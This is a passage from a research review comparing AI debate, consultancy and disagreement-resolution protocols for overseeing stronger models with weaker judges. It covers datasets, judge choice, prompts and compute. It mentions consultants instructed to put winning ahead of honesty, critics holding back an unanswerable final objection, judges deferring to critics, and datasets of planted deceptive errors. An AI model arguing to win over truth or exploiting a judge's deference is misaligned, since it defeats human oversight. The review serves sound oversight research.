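For the two open protocols, Kenton and colleagues reused existing runs, selecting the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the agent gave when asked directly. The consultant therefore never chose a side. Its instructions put winning ahead of honesty, and the answer it was assigned happened to be its own. A consultant that could choose might argue differently.

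| | Hidden article | No hidden text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 384 | 640 | 128 |
| Debate compared with assigned consultancy | Debate better | Debate better | Debate better, significance unclear |
| Debate compared with naive judge | Better for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B | Better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
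| Agent's own answer correct | 88% | 84% | 71% |

On the hidden-article questions, every judge did best by reading the article. Even Gemma 7B did better with the article than with a stronger model's debate about it.

The evidence for debate was thin on the questions without hidden text. Kenton's group gives most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Even GPT-3.5's gain would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four judges.

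The sample sizes also limit what the study can show about any single dataset. For a judge who is right 75% of the time, 128 questions give a margin of error of about 7.5 points, compared with 3.4 points for all 640 questions without hidden text. The image results rest on one dataset, and the paper reports them inconsistently. According to the main text, consultancy is significantly worse than the other protocols on images, but an appendix excludes images from the cases where debate and consultancy clearly differ.

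When the agent defended its own answer, debate made judges much better at noticing wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Open consultancy still produced higher overall accuracy on the hidden-article questions, where the agent's right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by about 7 to 1. At that ratio, debate must catch about 7 more percentage points of wrong answers to make up for each point of right answers it loses. On the image questions, where the agent was wrong more often, it needs to catch only 2.4 more. Which open protocol is more accurate therefore depends partly on how hard the dataset is for the agent.

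Changing the number of rounds, the speaking order or the number of candidate speeches had little effect. The group also read 24 debates that its strongest judge got wrong. On PrOntoQA, 11 of 12 failures came from the judge's faulty logic, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. On TruthfulQA, 6 of 12 concerned ambiguous questions, which are as much a problem with the dataset as with the judge.

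A later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found large gains from debate without any hidden text for three of five model pairs, so the weak results of 2024 may not hold for newer models. The comparison is indirect, because the later paper let critics agree with the proposer and used a different score. The datasets have also become easier for leading models. By 2026, Elasky's team was listing graduate-level science of the kind in GPQA among the things these models do well, and GPQA was probably the hardest text dataset of the nine.

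### Choosing and repairing datasets in 2026

Most of the datasets that Elasky's team considered for that study were either saturated or badly labelled. The team's models had saturated HumanEval+, the logic sets ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves, and the original ARC-AGI. The team dropped OMNI-Math and the programming sets BigCodeBench and APPS because of wrong labels, and corrected IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, before using it. ARC-AGI had been the more informative of the two datasets in February, but it was saturated by June, after the team had moved to stronger models.

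The main experiments used 976 problems from CodeContests+, a programming set with improved tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI. A puzzle answer is correct only if it matches a hidden grid exactly, so the labels are highly reliable. But 120 puzzles is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for debate's 14-point gain with the Gemini pair is wide, from 6 to 23 points.

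BigCodeBench shows how much labels can matter. In their first repair of the benchmark, Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 tasks and ambiguous specifications in 208. Fixing these problems raised judge accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than the gap between debate and consultancy in most studies so far.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a second repair, which found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks (57%). The problems included 552 ambiguous specifications, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests that a trivial program could pass. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no real file system allows.

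To help find these faults, the team ran a debate on every original task, reasoning that when two careful debaters disagree, the task itself may be at fault. A language model then read each transcript alongside the specification, tests and reference solution, and listed any defects. Software resolved the clear cases, and reviewers handled the rest. The reference solution had to pass every proposed test. The team changed 768 tasks, left 368 unchanged and excluded four whose ambiguity it could not resolve. The process independently found nine of ten faults that users had publicly reported.

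A test that accepts the reference solution may also accept wrong programs, and it will accept any mistake in the reference. The team compared its automatic reviewer with a stronger model on only five transcripts. The two agreed on all five, which is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 57%.

The repair also raises doubts about an earlier result. In the February experiments, when both proposed programs were wrong, judges usually accepted at least one after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako blamed gullible judges, who saw two confident debaters and assumed one must be right. The later paper attributes the same result to faulty specifications and tests, and says the original analysis did too. The two accounts also name different versions of the dataset. If the later explanation is right, some of those judges were accepting correct programs. Repeating the February debates on the newest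 version would help show which explanation is right.

Using that version to compare protocols carries some risk of circularity. Debates helped select which faults to repair, so the repaired set may be cleanest where debate used to do badly. Faults that mislead a consultancy judge but cause no disagreement between debaters are more likely to remain.

### FindTheFlaws

Recchia and colleagues released *FindTheFlaws* in 2025 to supply the error locations that other datasets lack. Of Kenton's nine datasets, only PrOntoQA had them. Without them, a fall in accuracy on harder questions is difficult to interpret, because judges may be finding sound arguments harder to follow, or debaters on both sides may have started using bad ones.

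The collection has five datasets, which obtained their flaws in different ways:

- Adversarial MedQA uses GPT-4's own answers to medical exam questions, chosen so that 80% were wrong. Two clinicians assessed each answer, spending a median of 29 minutes per question.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has step-by-step science solutions. GPT-4 drafted deceptive versions, and experts, most of them with PhDs, revised 165 of the 198. They aimed for errors that would fool a non-expert with internet access.
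- Modified TheoremQA takes expert solutions in mathematics and related fields and inserts an error with GPT-4. The researchers checked each one by hand and kept 95 questions.
- Python650 pairs programming problems with either a correct program or one in which GPT-4 had planted a bug and then failed to find it. Each program comes with an argument for it and an argument against it, and two programmers reviewed both.
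- CELS contains model-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. At least two specialists marked every sentence.

Writing good wrong answers is hard even for experts. The researchers changed the answer options in the GPQA set in 19 cases, most often because the experts could not build a convincing argument for the wrong answer. In Python650, annotators found faults in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict, so a correct verdict did not reliably indicate sound reasoning.

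The sizes and scores below come from the AAAI 2026 version of Recchia and colleagues' paper. Usable items are those that passed the experts' checks. The last two columns show how often the best model and an expert baseline identified the marked error.

| Dataset | Usable items (total) | Best model | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 222 (319) | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 382 (396) | 69.1% | 78.5% |
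| Modified TheoremQA | 190 (190) | 87.4% | 90.5% |
| Python650, arguments for the wrong verdict | 1,266 (1,296) | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| CELS Law | 40 (40) | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| CELS Lojban | 120 (192) | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| CELS Surgery | 212 (220) | 81.9% | 84.6% |

The GPQA and TheoremQA baselines come from OpenAI's o3 model, not from humans. o3 had the correct solution alongside the flawed one, so any model that scores below these baselines is missing errors that a comparison with the right answer would reveal.

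Scores like these help experimenters choose who should judge and who should argue. Llama 3.3 70B was right 68% of the time when separating correct programs from buggy ones in Python650, compared with 87% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 98% for human experts. Llama could therefore be the judge and Claude the agent. The same model may suit different roles in different subjects. For example, the small reasoning model o3-mini was among the best at finding errors in medicine but did badly in law.

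Accuracy alone can mislead here as well. Recchia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 67% accurate in judging both medical and science solutions. In medicine it accepted 94% of the right solutions and 44% of the wrong ones, compared with 38% and 4% in science. A protocol that made this judge more sceptical would probably improve its judgments in medicine and worsen them in science, so a test set limited to one subject could give the wrong impression of the protocol.

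FindTheFlaws has also saturated quickly. In March 2025, Lojban was the only subject in which every model tested fell well short of the experts, and o3, released the following month, matched the experts there. The datasets remain useful with weaker judges but are less useful for studying how to supervise the best current models. Many of the flaws are also artificial, and Recchia's group cautions that a model trained to deceive might make different ones.

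### Are questions with known answers the wrong test?

Oversight matters most for work such as planning research or designing experiments, where nobody has an answer key. Results on code and logic puzzles may not carry over to such work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky's team accepts that this is an open question and describes its tasks as calibrated testbeds, hard enough for weak judges to fail and structured enough to check. There is reason for caution, because judges failed in different ways even on these two tasks, mostly adopting the proposer's way of seeing the problem on the puzzles and mostly taking shortcuts on code.

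The tasks need an answer key that the experimenter can see but the judge can't. Without one, researchers can't distinguish a protocol that makes judges right from one that only makes them confident. A question with a known answer can still be hard to argue about. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an agent that must name the most likely next word in an unfinished document. The agent may have an excellent guess but be unable to explain the patterns behind it, so debate could reward a different word that is easier to defend. Experimenters could test whether this happens by hiding the rest of a finished document and using its next word as the key. A common test set could include such tasks alongside mathematics and code.

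Labels become less certain as tasks get closer to real expert work. In the medical dataset, neither clinician reached the official answer on 97 of the 319 questions, and Recchia's group left those questions out of its main results. Excluding them was sensible for measuring models, but it removed many of the cases in which qualified people disagree. A common test set could keep such questions as a separate group and compare the judge's verdict with each expert's opinion.

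## How the choice of judge changes the result

Two research groups could run the same protocol on the same questions and still get different results because they used different judges. The first run of SOlib used only one judge, GPT-4o mini. When Kenton's group tried four, debate beat the naive judge for some but not others. A common framework could specify one judge to represent all judges only if the results also held for stronger and weaker judges, for judges with different habits, and for people as well as models.

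### Five pairs of agent and judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal kept the protocol fixed and changed the models. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. The two then give two rounds of speeches, and neither sees the other's speech in a round until that round ends. Finally, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

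The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution for two rounds without a critic. The researchers also ran a short version of each format. The judge sees only the solution in one, and both the solution and the critic's opening statement in the other.

The table covers the programming problems of CodeContests+ and the logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The critics' scores are calculated from the published error rates. "Checked the answer" is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. The figure for consultancy comes first, followed by the figure for debate.

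| Task and pair (stronger model / judge) | Solves the task alone | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, solution only | Checked the answer | Debate minus consultancy, macro-F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% → 98% | +14 |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% → 91% | +14 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% → 100% | +16 |
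| Code, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% → 31% | +1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% → 53% | 0 |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points with a simpler judge prompt. Debate made no significant difference for the other two judges, but those tests could not reliably detect gains below about 3 to 5 points, so a smaller benefit is possible.

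### What separates the judges that gained

Elasky's team found two conditions that held for the first three pairs and failed for the last two. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's objection rather than summarize it as testimony.

More obvious explanations do not account for which pairs gained from debate. The smaller Qwen pair has a wider gap in solving ability than the larger one, yet it did not gain from debate. All the stronger models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing.

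One programming problem is an example of useful checking. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total. When the Qwen judge saw only the solution, it traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the total for $n$ nodes can never be below $2n-1$, but the program rejected only totals below $n$. The judge then tried three nodes and a total of 3. The program built a tree whose actual total was 5, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

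In all five pairs, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the results cannot show whether both are necessary. The gpt-oss pair is especially hard to interpret. The paper attributes part of the problem to the judge's failure to check the critic, but the critic was about six points worse than the judge at classifying solutions, so even a careful judge might have gained little from it.

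The successful judges may also have relied on the critic more than their checking rates suggest. With debate, their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so simply taking the critic's vote would have given labels of about the same quality. In the team's later figures, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop. But the team suspected that judges were mostly accepting the critic's vote without scrutiny, which would be dangerous unless the critic were honest.

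### A stronger judge and a shorter debate

In the clearest test of judge strength, Elasky's team changed only the judge. They took the finished code transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, a judge as strong as the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 under consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 under debate. Debate's lead shrank from 14 points to 3.3, though it was still significant.

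A benchmark with the larger judge would have reported a quarter of the effect from the same debates. A very weak judge is not a safe choice either, as Qwen3-4B shows. Kenton's group had seen a similar pattern on questions without hidden text. Their weakest judge and the judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse with debate than with no help. Debate may help most when the judge is weak enough to need a critic but can still make use of the criticism.

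All three judges that gained got the whole benefit from the critic's opening statement. Their verdicts after the opening alone matched their verdicts after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Later speeches did lead the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, to change 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but its macro-F1 did not improve. A protocol designer who wants only a label could therefore stop after one critique, which used about half as many tokens as a full debate on the code problems. The experiment did not train any models, so later speeches might still be useful in training.

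Judges also start with different biases. When they saw only the solution, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B tended to accept too many answers, whereas Opus 4.5 rejected many correct ones. The critic's opening made the Qwen judge 35 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. It made Opus 33 points more likely to accept a right solution and 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one. An experiment with only one of these two judges could therefore suggest that critics mainly reassure judges (Opus) or mainly make them more skeptical (Qwen).

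### The mathematics results

In June 2026 the team added competition mathematics, with 721 to 745 problems per pair. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 in each format.

| Stronger model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
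| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The gpt-oss judge had gained nothing from debate on code, but on this task debate's lead over consultancy was significant. How a judge responds to debate on one task therefore does not reliably predict how it will respond on another.

These results are less impressive when compared with the solution-only scores in the first column. Consultancy lowered every judge's score by 7 to 11 points. Full debate raised the score by 5 points for the larger Qwen pair, left it level for gpt-oss and lowered it by 5 points for the smaller Qwen pair. Much of debate's lead over consultancy in mathematics came from the harm that consultancy's one-sided defence did to judges' scores. On code and logic, by contrast, the three judges that gained from debate scored 15 to 19 points higher than they did with the solution alone.

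### People and models judging the same claims

All of those judges were language models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both human and AI judges on 100 pairs of statements about science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research and then decided such flights were not viable.

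Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who argued for assigned statements over three rounds of at most 100 words per turn. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. In assigned consultancy, participants questioned a single Claude consultant instead. The study kept data from 507 people in five conditions, but the main comparison includes only 92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy.

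People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). Yet their average confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

The p-value for debate comes from comparing people's final answers with their own earlier ones. Nineteen of the 92 switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. But this group happened to start below 50% correct, so some improvement would be likely even if people had just guessed again. The group's final score, 53 out of 92, is not significantly better than guessing.

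The rest of the study provides better evidence. Participants in two other conditions also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with anyone. Calculated from the published percentages, accuracy across all three groups (324 people) rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these people, 58 corrected a mistake and 25 gave up a right answer, a split that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Debate probably helps people with these questions, but by about 10 percentage points rather than 16.

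Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The combined debate groups finished 10 points ahead of the consultancy group, but the margin of error was about 12 points, mainly because the consultancy group was small. The consultancy group also earned an average of £11.48 an hour, compared with £16.93 for the main debate group, which may have affected how hard people tried.

The model judges gave mixed results:

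| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

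The paper's title slightly oversimplifies the results in this table. One model improved significantly, and all but Gemma still ended with higher scores than the people. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so the larger ones had little room to improve. People's improvement shows that they learned something from the debates, but it doesn't show that they were better judges than the models.

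The three small models also strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Carro and colleagues showed each judge every debate in both orders. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. If the true side had always come first, debate would have appeared to raise Llama's accuracy by 9 points, but averaged over both orders it lowered accuracy by 12. Claude Sonnet 4 had no significant order bias.

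To make the models start out as mistaken as people, the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. Across both beliefs, debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o (by 7 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (by 10), but not that of the other three large models. Among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. Among people who really held the false belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but there were only 45 of them and the change was not significant after correction. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt told models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons. A model that kept its assigned belief may just have been following the first instruction.

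Using several copies of one model does not solve the problem of choosing a judge. When Carro and colleagues grouped human judges into threes after the fact and took majority votes, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. The same procedure with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain. Panels of seven mixed models improved by 6 points when they discussed the question after the debate, while panels of seven Claude copies did not improve. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not have come from mixing models.

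### People who know that the model is usually right

In the experiments by Carro's group, people did not know which answer Claude itself would have chosen, but real supervisors often will. Recchia and colleagues studied the case where people do know the AI's answer, in two experiments and in their reanalysis of the MMLU trial by Bowman's group.

In the MMLU trial, people who answered correctly had sent the chat assistant an average of 4.5 messages, and people who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. A repeat of the trial with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The pattern did not appear in the QuALITY conversations, where the questions were about an unfamiliar story and hardly anyone could already know the answer. This fits the suggestion that people deferred to the assistant only when they did not know the answer.

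In the first experiment, where each person answered only four questions, reading an argument for each option did not help people score higher than they would have by simply deferring to the model. The extended version of the paper reports that reading both arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but these were only a quarter of all questions, so the gain has little effect on the overall score. The two versions of the paper also differ on whether people talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, would have been less help.

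In the second experiment, each of the 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. They gave a probability for each option at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer, and after researching it online. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

The guidance did not help, and in the first of two waves of participants it lowered accuracy from 74% to 72%. One reason may be that the guidance was poor. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

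The freelancers' written explanations suggest why research made them more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several looked for evidence against the answer, found none they could understand, and took that as support. One participant wrote that there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Unlike favouring the first argument, this weakness depends on the model's reputation, so the same person could judge an anonymous debate well but a trusted assistant poorly. A benchmark with human judges would therefore also have to specify what they know about the agent, what they can look up and how long they have.

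### What a single model judge can stand for

A benchmark with one model judge can show which protocol leads that model to the most accurate verdicts. This is what a developer needs to know if the same model will supply the rewards in training, at least until training changes the agents. The benchmark can also reveal a faulty protocol, such as one that makes a competent judge less accurate than when it sees only the answer.

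A benchmark that uses a model as the judge cannot show how much a protocol would help people. When Carro and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, its accuracy fell by 6 points after debate and 8 after consultancy, while people judging the same claims improved after debate. A benchmark with Sonnet 4 as its only judge would have ranked the two protocols about equal and suggested that neither was worth using. A benchmark could just as easily overstate how much a protocol helps people. Debate helped Opus 4.5 a great deal as a judge, but nobody has tested whether those critiques would help a human programmer.

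An easy improvement would be to save the transcripts and have several models judge them, as Elasky's team did with its two Qwen judges. Each model should also judge the answers without a transcript, and see the two sides of a debate in both orders. Reusing transcripts works less well for consultancies in which the judge asks questions, because a different judge would have asked different questions.

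People could then judge a sample of the same transcripts. If each person judged only once, a study would need nearly 400 people per protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference in final accuracy (about 59% versus 49%). That is more than four times the size of the main human groups so far. Until someone runs such a study, a model judge's ranking is at best a reason to test the leading protocols with human judges.

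## What a shared framework should fix and what it should leave open

The judge is one of several settings that experimenters must choose before they can compare protocols. Four studies chose very differently.

| Setting | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 school arithmetic problems | 128 questions from each of nine datasets | 976 programming problems, 120 logic puzzles | 620 expert-level questions on which two agents disagreed |
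| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Four models | A weaker model from the agents' own family | GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B |
| Judge prompts | Same verdict prompt throughout | One per protocol | Two versions, compared on some pairs | One per protocol |
| Turns and length | Two or four turns, word cap | Three rounds, 150 words a turn | Two rounds, fixed length per speech | Up to five turns, 150 words a turn in debate |
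| Compute | Not matched | Not matched | Partly checked | Matched only by maximum turns |
| Who picks the answer | Experimenters | Mostly experimenters | Agents | Agents, who may switch in one protocol |
| Main score | ASD | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |

A framework could fix all of these settings, but a protocol consists largely of such settings, so each one the framework fixes rules out some protocols.

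A shared framework can fix a few settings with little downside. One is the order of the answers, which is easy to randomize. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favoured an answer for its position, and more so in debate than in other protocols. They also report that when Khan's group used a single order, the correct answer always came first.

A shared framework should also set a rule for handling failed runs. In one condition tested by Jiang and colleagues, 6 of 72 debates failed to finish, compared with 1 of 72 runs of the rival protocol, and the published accuracies exclude these failures. If hard questions cause more failures, excluding them favors the protocol that fails more often. Elasky's team used a fairer method and compared protocols only on questions that every protocol completed.

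### Should every protocol use the same judge?

A fixed judge makes scores comparable, but it excludes protocols that train their judge, such as prover-verifier games. It may also suit some protocols better than others. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions directly than for judging debates, because users mostly ask questions and developers choose training methods by their results on question-answering benchmarks. If they are right, scores from an off-the-shelf judge understate how well debate can work. A judge given a little training on debates might then beat the naive judge, but they did not test this.

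A judge trained on thousands of debates about mathematics may improve simply by learning mathematics. A framework could fix the starting model and the number of training questions, then train the naive judge on the same questions without the debates. A gain over that baseline would be better evidence for the protocol.

### Turns, words and compute

Limits on length stop an agent from winning just by writing more. Kenton and colleagues set their 150-word limit partly because judges may prefer longer arguments. The limits have done little harm so far. Extra rounds made no clear difference in their study, SOlib's first run or the experiments by Elasky's team, though the tasks in all three were short.

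The theory of debate gives more reason to worry about length, as Ethan Elasky argued in a reply to the post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026). Theoretical protocols explore trees of arguments that are often too large to write out. If each side must put its whole case in one speech, debate can settle only problems in the class MA, roughly those for which a judge can check a complete written proof with the help of random choices. Complexity theorists believe this class is much smaller than PSPACE, the class in the original debate proposal.

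A fixed last turn also lets critics save their best objection until nobody can answer it, which, according to the same post, happened in a recent training project. American policy debate, a school and college format, bans new arguments in the closing speeches for this reason. Elasky suggested a similar rule for AI debaters and pointed to a 2020 proposal by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in which a debater can give up part of its reward in exchange for another round. A framework with a fixed number of turns would exclude that proposal. Another commenter, David Africa, warned that extra roles and rules make protocols harder to analyse and may weaken self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself.

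It seems better to cap the total amount of text and let designers divide it among turns. But even a cap can distort arguments. Policy debaters respond to time limits by reading at about 300 words a minute, and an agent with a token limit might learn an equally unnatural shorthand.

Capping what the judge reads does not equalize compute, because agents also produce private reasoning and discarded drafts. Debate may win only because two agents do more work than one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tried to rule this out with double consultancy, in which two consultants each wrote and defended a solution without seeing the other's work, and the judge labelled both solutions.

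The paper reports the macro-F1 of double consultancy minus that of single consultancy as Δ = +0.021 (p = 0.24) for the larger Qwen pair and Δ = −0.056 (p = 0.003) for the smaller pair. It concludes that doubling consultancy's compute "does not close the gap to debate", but neither figure compares double consultancy with debate.

The conclusion probably still holds for the larger pair. Double consultancy scored 0.717 and debate 0.833, and the 95% confidence interval for the second consultant's contribution has an upper limit of +5.6 points, well below debate's 14-point lead. For the smaller pair, debate had no lead over consultancy (−0.2 points, p = 0.93). That pair's single-consultancy score was 0.694 in this check but 0.741 in the main results, a difference nearly as large as the reported effect. The check used only one family of prompts, which may explain the discrepancy.

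A second consultant may also be a poor use of extra compute. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that a different kind of debate, in which models discuss a problem to improve their own answers, did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses. A majority vote over several verdicts from the same judge would be a simple baseline for oversight protocols too.

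### One prompt or the best prompt?

Publishing a single prompt for everyone makes a study easy to repeat, but the prompt may favour one protocol. Elasky's team found a clear case of this in its original judge prompt, which told judges to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, name a failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt. The team noticed judges inventing counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and overruling debaters even when both had correctly endorsed a program. So it removed all four instructions and had the judges read the same transcripts again.

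| Judge and prompt | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Debate's lead, points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 | 0.121 |

With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt raised consultancy by 8 points and barely changed debate. The team says this is because the sceptical instructions led this judge to reject correct programs when no critic supported them. About half of debate's original lead therefore came from a prompt that made consultancy worse.

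The simpler prompt is not better for every judge. With gpt-oss-20B, it lowered macro-F1 by 2 to 7 points in all four formats. Part of the drop may be a software problem, because the program could read only 87% of debate verdicts, down from over 99%. The simpler prompt also turned debate's 1.4-point lead over consultancy (p = 0.23) into a 1.6-point deficit (p = 0.27), though neither difference was significant. Kenton and colleagues tried another apparently harmless change, asking the judge to reason before answering, and found that it made no difference or lowered accuracy.

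*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats 7.3 points as the estimate that is robust to the choice of prompt, but two prompts are too few to establish that. A fairer rule would be to give every protocol the same number of attempts to find a good prompt on practice questions, then compare the protocols using their best prompts. In the Qwen case this also gives 7.3 points, because the simpler prompt was better for both protocols.

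### Letting agents change their minds

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues presented disagreement resolution, a protocol in which agents may switch answers. Most debate experiments keep each agent's answer fixed. In one of their examples, the agents had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7 and give the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6. In the debate, GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds without ever producing a solution that used it, because the rules did not allow it to concede.

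In each turn, an agent lists every point where the two agents disagree, says which has the stronger case on each, and reports low, medium or high confidence in its answer. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (a larger set covering 285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard set of expert questions). Two agents answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions that exactly one agent got right. The baselines were the naive judge and a form of double consultancy in which each agent argued alone for five turns and the judge then picked a winner. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three datasets and two judges. The last column gives the accuracy of the better agent in each pair.

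| Agents | Naive judge | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Both pairs | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of agents, dataset and judge, and eight of those differences were significant. This is strong evidence that it works better than this version of debate with these agents.

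The baselines need to be chosen more carefully. On every question, exactly one of the two agents was right, so a judge who tossed a coin between their answers would score 50%, and debate did no better. The naive judge's 19.6% isn't directly comparable, because this judge had to choose among all the options without knowing which two the agents had picked. A naive judge who knew those two answers would be a fairer comparison. A supervisor who always trusted the better agent would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution.

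The researchers partly dealt with this by repeating the comparison on a subset where each agent was right about half the time, so that always trusting one of them would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution won in 11 of 12 combinations, averaging about 59% accuracy compared with 42% for debate, so its advantage doesn't come only from deferring to the better agent. But the debate figure is suspiciously low. In one combination it was 24%, so the judge either sided with the wrong agent most of the time or often chose an answer that neither agent had given.

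The two protocols differed in more than the freedom to switch. Debaters had 150 words per turn, while agents in disagreement resolution wrote four to six reasoning steps and a list of conflicts. The judge's instructions also differed, and in disagreement resolution the judge learned whether the agents had agreed. Running both with the same length limit and judge prompts as similar as possible would show how much the freedom to switch contributes.

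### What happens if one agent refuses to concede?

The agents reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini as judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607, so in practice the agents decided the outcome. Jiang and colleagues consider it an advantage for weak judges that the result depends so little on the judge. With GPT-4 added as a judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each dataset but trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones.

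A judge who accepts any consensus will not catch a false claim that the agents agree on. Readers can use the published counts of agents' choices to calculate how readily each agent switched while the two disagreed.

| Agent | Switched when its answer was right | Switched when its answer was wrong |
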